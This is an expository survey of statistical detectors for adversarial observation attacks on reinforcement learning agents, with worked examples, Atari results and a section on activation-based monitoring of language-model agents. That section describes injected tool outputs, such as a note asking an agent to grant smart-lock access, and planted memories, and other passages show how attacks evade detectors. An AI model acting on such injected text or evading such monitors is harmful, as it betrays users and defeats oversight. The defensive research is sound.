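# Detecting Adversarial Observations in Reinforcement Learning with Thresholds on Test Statistics

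## The decision a detector makes about each observation

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act step by step in an environment. A trained agent depends on what it observes, so someone who can alter its camera images or sensor readings can steer it into bad actions without changing anything else. Designers can train the agent to be less affected by small alterations, or they can use a detector to monitor the data for signs of tampering. The detector computes a number from each observation or stretch of behaviour and raises an alarm if that number is too far from the values seen in runs without an attacker.

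### What the attacker changes

The video game Pong, a simple form of table tennis, has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The environment is the game, and its state at any moment consists of the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The agent receives an observation instead of the state itself. The observation in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) is four recent frames of the screen, each of 84 by 84 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. The policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into probabilities over three actions: moving the paddle up, moving it down or leaving it still. The agent gets a reward of 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. An episode ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the total reward, or return, lies between −21 and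 21.

An attacker could interfere at several places in this loop. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Adversarial observations are the case in which the attacker reaches only what the agent receives. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this case its standard formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward function, probabilities *p* for the next state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The adversarial version adds a set *B(s)* of the observations that the attacker may present when the truth is *s*. (The notation uses *s* both for the true state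 and for what an honest sensor would deliver.) One step then runs as follows:

$$\hat{s}_t \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The attacker chooses the altered observation, the policy π samples an action based on it, and the environment applies that action to the true state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car with a wrong GPS position, which plans a route that would be sensible from that position and hits a wall. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm whose camera image contains added noise while the object on the table does not move.

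The set *B(s)* usually takes the form of a perturbation budget ε, a cap on how far any single coordinate of the observation may move:

$$\|\hat{s}_t - s_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

For the Pong agent, a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change each of 28,224 pixel values by up to a hundredth of the range from black to white, or about two and a half of 256 grey levels. The same change could be large or negligible for a joint angle in radians, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing the observation's units and scaling.

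*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) treats this model as a two-player game in which the attacker gains exactly what the agent loses. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, stress that the players have unequal information. The attacker knows the true state, and the strongest attackers also know the values the agent assigns to its actions, while the agent has only the altered observation. A deployed detector also lacks the true observation, so it cannot subtract it from the one it received and has to look for indirect traces of the attack. Venkatesh and colleagues also exclude from the model larger, semantic changes to an image, which fall outside the ε-ball.

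Attackers usually compute the perturbation from the policy's gradient, shifting each coordinate in the direction that most weakens the policy's preferred action. *Gimitest* (2026) traces this method back to attacks on image classifiers. Attackers can also work without access to the gradient. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has only recordings of the task done safely, and searches for perturbations on a substitute policy.

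In Tekgul and Marchal's 2021 experiments, an undefended Pong agent won every game 21 to 0 on clean frames. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Under a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.01, its average return over ten episodes fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible score. A second agent, which Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations, kept its perfect score at that budget, but at 0.02 it fell to −14.6 under the same attack and to about −20.5 or lower under four others. Robust training meant that the agent failed only at a larger budget, but it still failed, which is a large part of the case for having a detector as well. Attacks do less damage in some tasks. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight sensor values, *RoAd-RL* (2026) found that a DQN agent's normalised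 score across a range of budgets dropped to 0.793 under the one-step attack and to 0.848 under an iterated one.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

For each observation, the detector tests the null hypothesis that the observation is clean against the alternative that an attacker has altered it. It computes a test statistic, a single number whose size counts as evidence of an attack, and compares it with the baseline distribution, the spread of values that the statistic takes on clean runs. If the distance from the baseline exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the null hypothesis and raises an alarm.

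Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, use the rule in its plainest form. They run the agent without an attacker, record the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a statistic *T* (theirs measures the curvature of the policy's loss around an observation), and flag an observation *o* when

$$\frac{|T(o) - \mu|}{\sigma} > t.$$

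Suppose the statistic has a mean of −0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10 on a clean run. With a threshold of *t* = 3, the detector flags a new observation that scores −0.05, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, but passes one that scores −0.15, which is 2.5 standard deviations above. The numbers are invented, but their signs match Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's results in Atari games, where the statistic was generally negative on clean frames and clearly larger on attacked ones.

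Passing the test does not show that an observation is clean. It shows only that the statistic took a value that clean observations also take. The detector can therefore err in two directions, and two rates describe how often it does. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that it flags. The true positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of attacked cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. To put figures on the example, assume that clean scores follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation above, and that attacked scores follow one with the same spread centred on −0.05:

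| Threshold *t* | Scores that pass | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.60 to −0.20 | 4.6% | 93% |
| 3 | −0.70 to −0.10 | 0.27% | 69% |
| 4 | −0.80 to 0.00 | 0.006% | 31% |

At *t* = 4 the detector does not flag the observation that scored −0.05. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the statistic does no better than chance, and 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. In the example it is about 0.99, although the detector at *t* = 3 misses nearly a third of the attacked observations. The AUROC measures how well the statistic ranks cases, but it does not determine where the operator should put the threshold, which depends on how harmful false alarms and missed attacks are.

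### Measuring how far apart two distributions lie

Some statistics compare whole distributions, for instance the policy's action probabilities now and on clean runs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

A policy with two actions, up and down, might give them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 on the true observation, and 0.5 and 0.5 on an altered one. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the first pair to the second is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the attack reversed the preference to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76. Identical distributions give zero. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping *P* and *Q* in the first comparison gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. The divergence becomes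 infinite when *Q* assigns probability zero to something that *P* allows, which is a practical problem whenever a detector estimates *Q* from a limited number of clean episodes.

Theory supports watching the action probabilities. Under this threat model an attacker can do harm only by changing what the agent does, and Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on that harm. The strongest attacker can reduce a policy's expected discounted return by at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that any permitted perturbation causes. They measure the shift by total variation distance (0.4 in the example, the amount by which the probability of "up" fell), which is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is almost 20,000 times the largest single reward, so the bound guarantees a small loss only when the probabilities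 hardly change.

A detector also cannot compute the divergence in that theorem, since it would need the policy's output on the true observation, so it has to use a different quantity. Tekgul and Marchal's detector, for example, compares the pattern of successive actions in the current episode with the pattern in clean episodes.

### Attacks, noise and honest surprises

Real sensors are noisy, and real environments produce situations that the agent never met in training. An adversarial observation differs from noisy and unfamiliar ones because someone chose the change for its effect on the agent. Sensor noise does not depend on the agent's policy, and an unaltered observation of an unfamiliar situation is an accurate record of an environment that has changed since training.

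When observations contain many values, adversarial changes affect the policy much more than random noise of the same size. Tekgul and Marchal added random noise within the same budgets of up to 0.01 and saw no significant drop in the return of their Atari agents. This is probably because the effect of small changes on the policy's output is close to a weighted sum of the changes to the pixels. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each change so that they all push the output in the same direction, while changes with random signs mostly cancel. As a rough estimate, if all 28,224 pixels have weights of equal size, the attacker's total is 168 times the typical random one (the square root of 28,224). For LunarLander's eight sensor values, the same calculation gives a factor of less than three.

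Experiments confirm that noise can do harm. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), random noise caused moderate deviations in the actions, enough to make the ride unpleasant. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) disturbed three of the six agents that jointly control simulated robot hands, and counted safety violations as a cost. For one trained controller, random noise left the cost at 0.0, while an attack guided by the controller's own cost estimates raised it to 18.6 at the same budget. For another, whose cost was 66.1 without interference, noise raised it to 128.8 and the guided attack to 122.6. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) also found that changes chosen without reference to the policy could degrade its performance comparably to adversarial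 ones. A collapse in performance is therefore poor evidence that an attacker is present.

A large deviation from the baseline is not much better evidence of an attack. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) fitted eight detectors to 30 clean LunarLander runs and then introduced nine kinds of fault, with no attacker involved. Like the test above, these detectors learn what clean runs look like and score the distance from them. The best detector for each fault reached an AUROC of 0.999 on random sensor noise, 0.998 on sensors that intermittently read zero, and 0.997 on an abrupt shift in the range of the readings. On delayed readings, where each value is ordinary but arrives late, the best result was 0.697.

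Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the statistic would be unusual on a clean run like those in the baseline. It does not identify which alternative is true. If a failing sensor is as likely as an attack to push the statistic over the threshold, an alarm does not change the relative odds of the two. An operator can shift those odds with a statistic that responds to something attacks have and faults mostly lack, such as a perturbation that fits the particular policy, or with outside evidence such as a second sensor. The distinction hardly matters in some systems, because the right response to either is to stop and hand over to a safe controller, but it matters a great deal if an alarm sets off a security investigation.

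### Steps, windows and episodes

A "case" in the definitions of FPR and TPR can be a single step, a window of consecutive steps or a whole episode, and the same detector's rates differ greatly between them. The rule in the worked example decides at each step, and at *t* = 3 its FPR is 0.27% per step. Over a clean episode of 500 steps, it produces 1.35 false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, 74% of clean episodes would contain at least one false alarm. Consecutive observations resemble each other, so in practice false alarms tend to cluster and fewer episodes contain one, but the per-episode rate is still far above the per-step rate.

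Deciding over a window of observations gives a detector steadier evidence but delays its alarms. Tekgul and Marchal's detector ignored the first 400 steps of a Pong episode, because its estimate of the action pattern was still unstable, and then based its alarms on windows of 200 steps. It can catch a persistent attack that could not be detected from any single frame, but it cannot stop the first bad action. A decision about the whole episode comes even later and is mainly useful for working out what went wrong.

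Timing therefore requires a separate measure, the detection delay, which is the number of steps between the start of an attack and the first alarm. Mittag and colleagues apply the same measure to faults, which begin at step 166 of at most 500 in their runs. When a detector never raises an alarm, they record one at the last step of the episode, so their average delays mix late detections with missed ones.

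## Statistics taken from the policy network at one observation

A detector that must decide before the agent acts can use only the current observation and the policy network. It can measure how the network's output changes when the input changes slightly, or it can examine the network's internal activations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used the first approach in 2023 with two statistics they call first-order and second-order INRD (identification of non-robust directions).

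### How the policy responds to a small step

Both statistics start from a cost, the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities and a target distribution τ over actions:

$$J(s,\tau) = -\sum_a \tau(a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The detector takes the action *a\** that the policy prefers at the received observation $s_0$ and uses the target that gives this action probability 1. Every other term of the sum vanishes, leaving $J(s) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$. The cost is zero when the policy is certain of *a\** and grows as its probability falls. The target stays fixed while the detector varies the observation. (A DQN's estimated returns usually become probabilities through a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1.)

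The first-order statistic is the change in cost when the detector adds a little random Gaussian noise η to the observation:

$$\mathcal{K}(s_0,\eta) = J(s_0+\eta) - J(s_0).$$

If the noise lowers the probability of the preferred action from 0.90 to 0.80, the statistic is log(0.90/0.80), or about 0.12. The idea comes from image classification, where random noise changes a classifier's output differently for attacked images than for clean ones.

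Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that the mean change in cost under small noise was reasonably well separated between clean and attacked observations, although a linear approximation suggests that the statistic should not work very well. Let *g* be the gradient of the cost at $s_0$, meaning the list of rates at which the cost changes with each pixel. For small noise $\eta$, the change in cost is roughly $g \cdot \eta$. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so this approximation has a mean of zero at both clean and attacked observations, and only its spread could differ. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen concluded from the separation they found that the linear approximation was missing something important.

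The next term of the Taylor expansion can supply the difference. If *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost with respect to the pixels, then

$$J(s_0+\eta) \approx J(s_0) + g\cdot\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top H\,\eta.$$

When the noise in each pixel is independent with standard deviation *h*, the last term averages ½*h*² times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The mean of the first-order statistic therefore reflects the total curvature of the cost around the observation. A single draw measures this curvature poorly because the gradient term adds random variation with standard deviation *h* times the gradient's length.

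The second-order statistic removes that variation. It subtracts the linear prediction, and it replaces the random noise with one chosen step:

$$\mathcal{L}(s_0) = J(s_0+\eta) - \big[J(s_0) + g\cdot\eta\big], \qquad \eta = h\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1, so the step moves every pixel in the direction that raises the cost. (The letter *h* stands for the detector's own step size, which has nothing to do with the attacker's budget ε.) Putting the expansion into the definition cancels the first two terms:

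$$\mathcal{L}(s_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top H\,\eta.$$

The paper's expansion omits the factor of one half. This error does not affect the detector, because the detector measures the score in standard deviations from the clean mean, which cancels any constant factor.

A negative value means that the cost rose less than the gradient predicted. Suppose the policy gives its preferred action a probability of 0.90, which corresponds to a cost of 0.105, and the gradient predicts a rise of 0.60. If the probability falls to 0.74, the new cost is 0.305 and the statistic is −0.40. If it falls to 0.52, the new cost is 0.655 and the statistic is −0.05. These two statistics are the average clean and attacked scores, respectively, in the earlier invented example.

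The most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian would measure negative curvature more directly, since it is the curvature in the direction where the cost bends downward most. For the Pong observation, however, the Hessian has 28,224 squared, or about 797 million, entries. The second-order statistic needs only one gradient computation and two evaluations of the policy, one of which the agent has to perform anyway to choose its action. The statistic also needs no examples of attacks.

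A drawback is that the statistic depends on the gradient's length as well as on curvature. Dividing by that length makes the step longer where the policy is less sensitive, so two observations with the same curvature can have different scores. A very small gradient produces a very long step, over which a quadratic approximation may be inaccurate.

### Why an attack should change the curvature

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's explanation starts from how an attacker finds the altered observation. The attacker wants the policy to prefer some target action, while staying close to the true observation. They model this as minimising

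$$f(s) = J(s,\tau) + D(s),$$

where τ is now the attacker's target and *D* is a convex measure of distance from the true observation. They then assume that the attacked observation *s\** is a local minimum of *f*. Their Proposition 3.4 states that if no eigenvalue of the Hessian of *D* exceeds *c*, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian of $J(\cdot,\tau)$ at *s\** is at least −*c*.

The proof takes two lines. Let *v* be the unit eigenvector that belongs to the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$. At a local minimum the second derivative of *f* cannot be negative in any direction, so

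$$0 \le v^\top \nabla^2 f(s^*)\,v = v^\top \nabla^2 J(s^*,\tau)\,v + v^\top \nabla^2 D(s^*)\,v \le \lambda_{\min} + c.$$

Rearranging gives $\lambda_{\min} \ge -c$. If the cost curved downward more sharply than the distance penalty curved upward, the attacker could improve the attack by moving a little further along *v*, so *s\** would not be a minimum.

The bound applies to every direction, including the one along which the detector steps, so the statistic at an attacked observation should be no lower than about −½*c* times the squared length of the step. The argument assumes that the attack succeeded, meaning that the policy prefers the attacker's target action at the received observation. The proposition concerns the cost measured against the target action, while the detector measures it against the preferred action, and the two costs agree only if these actions are the same.

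The proposition does not cover clean observations. Training adjusts the network's weights over many observations and never optimises the pixels of a single one, so it neither prevents the cost from bending sharply downward as the pixels change nor forces it to. The test works only if clean observations have more negative curvature than attacked ones along the direction the detector uses. The evidence for this empirical premise is the gap that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen measured between clean and attacked frames in their Atari games. A different network or task could behave differently.

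The Hessian is also a problem for the networks that Atari agents usually have, which consist of linear layers and rectified linear units. These units pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones, so the action scores are piecewise linear in the pixels, and the cost −log π(*a\**|*s*) is convex within each piece. Its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues there, whether or not the observation is clean, so a negative score can arise only when the detector's step crosses into another piece. Taken literally, the proposition would hold at clean observations too and would not distinguish them from attacked ones.

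A version without second derivatives avoids this difficulty. Suppose that the cost has a gradient at *s\** and that the detector's step does not reach a point where *f* is lower than at *s\**. Then the cost can fall by no more than the distance penalty rises. The gradients of the two cancel at the minimum, so subtracting the linear terms gives

$$\mathcal{L}(s^*) \ge -\big[D(s^*+\eta) - D(s^*) - \nabla D(s^*)\cdot\eta\big] \ge -\tfrac{c}{2}\,\|\eta\|_2^2.$$

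This bounds the statistic directly for a step of finite size. It suggests that the cost's behaviour over the full length of the detector's step is useful, so the step size *h* matters a good deal. A step too short to leave the current linear piece would miss the negative curvature on clean observations, and one too long would leave the neighbourhood in which the attacked observation is a minimum.

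### Detection rates in seven Atari games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested both statistics against six attacks on double DQN agents in seven Atari games: Riverraid, RoadRunner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. Double DQN is a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating returns. The fast gradient sign method takes one step along the sign of the gradient. The momentum and Nesterov methods take many smaller steps and carry over part of each step into the next. DeepFool moves repeatedly toward the nearest boundary where the preferred action changes. The Carlini and Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the loss and the squared distance from the true observation, and Elastic Net adds a penalty that concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

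For comparison, they ran an odds-ratio test that Roth and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019. It estimates how much the odds between classes (here, actions) change on average under noise. The table gives the lowest and highest TPR across the seven games at an FPR of 1%, counting each observation as one case.

| Attack | Second-order INRD | First-order INRD | Odds-ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|
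| Fast gradient sign | 0.994–1.0 | 0.413–0.990 | 0.264–0.911 |
| Momentum | 0.910–1.0 | 0.470–0.991 | 0.499–0.929 |
| Nesterov | 0.865–1.0 | 0.574–0.997 | 0.517–0.925 |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 | 0.268–0.936 | 0.234–0.611 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.713–0.988 | 0.119–0.785 | 0.004–0.118 |
| Elastic Net | 0.687–0.943 | 0.212–0.743 | 0.014–0.210 |

The second-order statistic had the highest TPR in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack. The first-order statistic had a higher TPR against the Nesterov attack in Alien (0.997 to 0.996) and Seaquest (0.979 to 0.952). The gap was widest in Robotank, where the first-order statistic detected 11.9% of observations attacked with Carlini and Wagner perturbations and the second-order statistic detected 71.3%. These results fit the analysis above, in which both statistics respond to curvature but random variation in the gradient term obscures it in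 the first-order statistic.

The odds-ratio test nearly always failed against the Carlini and Wagner attack. In Seaquest, at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean observations, it flagged 0.4% of attacked ones. It did better against the gradient-sign attacks and DeepFool in Robotank, where it beat the first-order statistic and came close to the second-order one at high false positive rates.

The ranking of the attacks is odd if Proposition 3.4 is the explanation. The second-order statistic did worst against Carlini and Wagner's attack and its close relative, Elastic Net, even though Carlini and Wagner's objective has almost exactly the form that the proposition assumes. It did best against the fast gradient sign method, which does not minimise such an objective. That method takes the largest step the budget allows, whether or not the cost is still falling at the end of it, so the proposition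 does not bound the curvature at the point it reaches. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks violate their assumption, but argue that a hard limit on distance implicitly plays the role of the penalty *D*.

The constant *c* offers a partial explanation. If the attacker minimises κ*J* plus the squared distance, dividing by κ gives the form in the proposition with *c* = 2/κ. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to find the smallest change that succeeds, which tends to mean a small κ, a large *c* and a weak bound. Such an attack also keeps the observation close to the clean one, so the statistic can change less. An attacker who gives more weight to the target action has a larger κ and a tighter bound. This suggests that the statistic responds best to attacks that give the target action a lot of weight, which roughly matches the table, although the proof does not predict the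 detection rates.

Even the lowest detection rates would quickly expose an attacker who alters every frame. At a TPR of 0.713 per observation, the first alarm would come after 1.4 attacked frames on average if the frames were independent. But an attacker who needs to alter only one well-chosen frame would escape detection 29% of the time. None of the six attacks was designed to evade the detector, and attackers who optimise against the statistic lower its TPR considerably.

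Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen compared attacked observations with clean ones from the same games, and did not test sensor faults or unfamiliar situations. Their theory gives some reason to expect that random noise would not change the curvature, since nobody has optimised it against the policy. But the rule flags large deviations in either direction, while the theory predicts only a rise. A fault that lowered the statistic far enough would therefore set off an alarm, although the theory gives no reason to attribute a drop to an attack. A one-sided rule would avoid such alarms and allow a slightly lower threshold for the same FPR. If clean scores are normally distributed, the threshold for a 1% FPR would be 2.33 standard deviations instead of 2.58.

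### Distance from clean activations

The detector can also leave the input unchanged and check whether the network's internal response to it resembles those on clean runs. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the clean data vary in each direction.

The natural choice is to compute the statistic from the activations of the policy's last hidden layer. These form a vector *z* of *d* numbers, from which a final linear layer computes the scores of the actions. The designer records *z* on clean runs, groups the records by the action that the policy chose, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each group, with mean $\mu_a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_a$. The final layer can separate actions only if their activations lie in different regions, so a single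 Gaussian fitted to all the records would make the empty space between these regions look normal.

The squared distance from the group for action *a* is

$$M_a(z) = (z-\mu_a)^\top\,\Sigma_a^{-1}\,(z-\mu_a).$$

If clean activations have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, uncorrelated direction, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second. The test statistic is the distance to the nearest group, $M(z) = \min_a M_a(z)$.

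The Gaussian assumption provides a threshold without further data. Multiplying $z-\mu_a$ by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix turns it into *d* independent standard normal variables. $M_a$ is the sum of their squares, so it has a chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. To limit the FPR to α, the designer sets the threshold *q* to the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α.

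Taking the nearest group makes this threshold conservative. For a clean observation from group *a*, the minimum cannot be larger than $M_a$ itself, so

$$P(M > q) \le P(M_a > q) = \alpha.$$

This holds for every group and therefore for any mixture of them. The actual FPR is close to α when the groups are far apart and lower when they overlap. Suppose there are two dimensions and two actions, with standard deviations of 1 in each direction and centres four units apart. The 1% threshold on the squared distance is 9.21, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.03. Roughly a quarter of the clean observations farther than this from their own centre are within 3.03 of the other centre and are not flagged, so the FPR is about 0.7%.

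The same leniency applies to attacked observations. An attack that moves the activations from the centre of the "up" group to the centre of the "down" group changes the action and produces a distance of zero. The squared distance from the "up" centre would be 16, well over the threshold, but the detector has no information about which group the true observation belonged to. It can detect an attack only if the altered observation's activations are unusual for every action. The curvature statistic, by contrast, can in principle flag an observation with ordinary activations.

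The guarantee on false alarms also no longer holds if clean activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian. For example, a multivariate *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom looks much like a Gaussian near the centre but produces extreme values more often. For a single group with this distribution and a known mean and covariance, the nominal 1% threshold gives an FPR of 3.0% in two dimensions and about 24% in 512 dimensions, the width of the last hidden layer in the standard Atari DQN.

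High dimension makes the error worse because the chi-squared distribution becomes narrow relative to its mean. With 512 degrees of freedom, the mean is 512 and the 1% threshold is only about 589, so an observation whose deviations are all 8% larger than typical exceeds it. Large and small deviations in different coordinates average out under a Gaussian, but under the *t* distribution some observations have large deviations in all coordinates at once. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful for rectified linear units, because their outputs are never negative and are often exactly zero. If a unit stays at zero throughout the clean runs, the covariance matrix cannot be inverted, so the designer has to drop the unit, reduce the number of dimensions or add a small constant to the diagonal.

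Zhang, Sun and colleagues address part of this with two other versions of the distance. The robust version limits the influence of outliers on the estimated means and covariances. The distribution-free version uses conformal inference, which sets the threshold from the ranking of clean scores and so does not need the chi-squared formula. Both versions can correct the false alarm rate, but neither can detect an attack that leaves the activations where clean ones usually lie.

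Zhang, Sun and colleagues found the framework effective in experiments on Atari games, classic control tasks and autonomous driving scenarios. They designed it to detect random disturbances, adversarial observations and unfamiliar situations with the same statistic, so an alarm does not distinguish an attack from the other two. The curvature statistic, by contrast, at least has a theoretical connection to someone having optimised the input.

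### Activation distance in language-model agents

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen suggest that their curvature argument extends to language models, which also output a probability distribution from a high-dimensional input. But text consists of separate words or word fragments, so a detector cannot change it slightly along a gradient as it can a pixel. The detector could change the vectors that represent the words in the model, but an attacker who edits text does not change those vectors continuously. Activation distance avoids this problem because it requires only the model's response to the text as received.

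Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, apply it to groups of language-model agents that exchange messages while working on a task. Their detector, AcMAS, takes the activation vector of the model's final layer at the last word fragment that an agent generates. It scales each vector to length 1 and averages the vectors from clean runs into a prototype μ. The statistic for a new activation *z* is the cosine distance

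$$\delta = 1 - \cos(z,\mu),$$

and the detector flags an agent when it exceeds 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this statistic uses one centre for all behaviour and gives every direction equal weight. It also ignores the length of the vector. That seems to help: without the scaling to length 1, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, fell from 0.95 to 0.89 on one of the test sets. The choice of layer mattered more. F1 was 0.86 with activations from middle layers and 0.71 with activations from early ones.

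The attacked inputs were all text. Xu and colleagues inserted misleading passages into questions, altered the outputs of software tools, and planted false information in agents' memories. In one example, an agent searches a user's notes for a budget, and the tool returns a note with a request to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock. These are adversarial observations in the broad sense that the agent receives something other than what an honest source would have supplied. But the attacks had no perturbation budget ε, and the experiments did not cover altered images or sensor readings, so the results do not show whether activation distance would detect small pixel perturbations in an agent that receives camera images.

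With agents based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.995 across five test sets and two ways of scheduling the agents. Counting each agent at each step as one case, the TPR was 0.92 to 0.95 and the FPR was 0.04 to 0.07. With eight agents, three rounds and an FPR of 0.05, 71% of clean runs would contain at least one false alarm if the cases were independent. Extracting the activations took 2.3 milliseconds and computing the distance took less than one millisecond, together about 0.2% of the time the model took to generate its response.

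The experiments probably make detection look easier than it would be against an unfamiliar attack. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data that included labelled attacks, whereas the INRD and chi-squared thresholds need only clean data. In their example of a memory attack, the compromised agents also had their own standing instructions, which were to answer from the supplied passages and convince the other agents. The activation at the end of a response reflects the whole context, so some of the distance may come from these instructions and not from the false information.

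A change of task had a larger effect than most of the attacks. Xu and colleagues built the prototype from 100 clean runs of a commonsense question-answering task and tested the detector on agents using software tools. It flagged every clean case, an FPR of 1.00. Adding 100 clean runs of the new task to the prototype did not change the FPR, but adding 200 lowered it to 0.16 and adding 300 lowered it to 0.07.

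## Statistics taken from sequences of observations and actions

An altered observation can look normal and still be impossible given what came before it. *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze of three by three squares. The agent moves up from the bottom row into the centre square, but the attacker reports that it has reached the square above the centre. A detector that checks each observation separately does not flag this, because the agent could normally be in that square, but no single move leads from the bottom row to the top one. When the attack begins, the reported square's distance from known squares does not change, while the reported move's distance from known moves rises sharply.

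The false report can also make the next observation inconsistent. Suppose the agent, which is really in the middle row, now moves right. If the attacker reports its new position correctly, the agent appears to have moved diagonally. To avoid this second inconsistency, the attacker has to keep altering observations.

An attacker can also mislead an agent through an opponent's behaviour, without altering the agent's observations, and a single step can be weak evidence of this attack too. *Know Your Enemy* tried to recognise such opponents in competitive simulations from the victim's observations. Standard classifiers such as random forests reached at most about 71% accuracy from one time step.

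### Received and predicted observations

A detector can predict the current observation from earlier observations and actions, and compare the prediction with what arrives. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, did this for Atari games. Their neural network takes the last few frames and the actions that the agent chose, and generates the frame that should come next. The detector then runs the policy on both the received frame $o_t$ and the predicted frame $\tilde{o}_t$, and adds up the differences between the action probabilities:

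$$D_t = \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid \tilde{o}_t) - \pi(a \mid o_t)\big|.$$

The statistic lies between 0 and 2. For example, if the policy gives "up" and "down" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the predicted frame, but 0.1 and 0.9 on the received frame, the statistic is 1.6. The detector raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a fixed threshold.

Comparing actions instead of pixels matters because an adversarial change can be smaller than an ordinary prediction error. A change of 0.01 in every pixel of the Pong observation has a Euclidean length of 1.68. A predictor that draws the ball slightly out of place, so that eight pixels are off by 0.6 each, makes an error of 1.70. These lengths are about equal, but the attacker chose the adversarial change because it affects the policy, whereas the misplaced ball may hardly affect it.

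Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames per game and tested it with DQN agents in Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They attacked half of the time steps with a budget of 0.003, which is less than one of 256 grey levels, and counted only the attacks that changed the agent's action. Visual Foresight generally did better than three detectors designed for single images. It needed no examples of attacks, but it needed an accurate predictor. In Pong, less accurate versions of the predictor from earlier in its training gave worse detection. Lin and colleagues expected the method to suit games and controlled indoor robotics better than open environments, where the next image is hard to predict.

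Visual Foresight preceded the curvature test by six years, and other detectors appeared in between. The 2023 claim that the test was the first detection method in deep reinforcement learning is therefore mistaken.

Lin and colleagues also used the predicted frame to choose actions. When the detector flagged the received frame, the policy acted on the prediction instead, and the agents kept much of their score even when most steps were under attack.

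Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt Visual Foresight and found attacks that defeated it. A one-step gradient attack computes a new perturbation for each state, while a universal attack computes one perturbation and adds it to every state. In Pong, at a perturbation budget of 0.01, Visual Foresight restored the full return of 21 under the one-step attack. Under two universal attacks the return was 0.7 and 0.4, and under a third, built from gradients averaged over many states, it was −21, the same as with no defence. Visual Foresight was more effective in Freeway, where the return under the three universal attacks was 20.9 to 25.8, compared with 34 for an agent without attack or defence.

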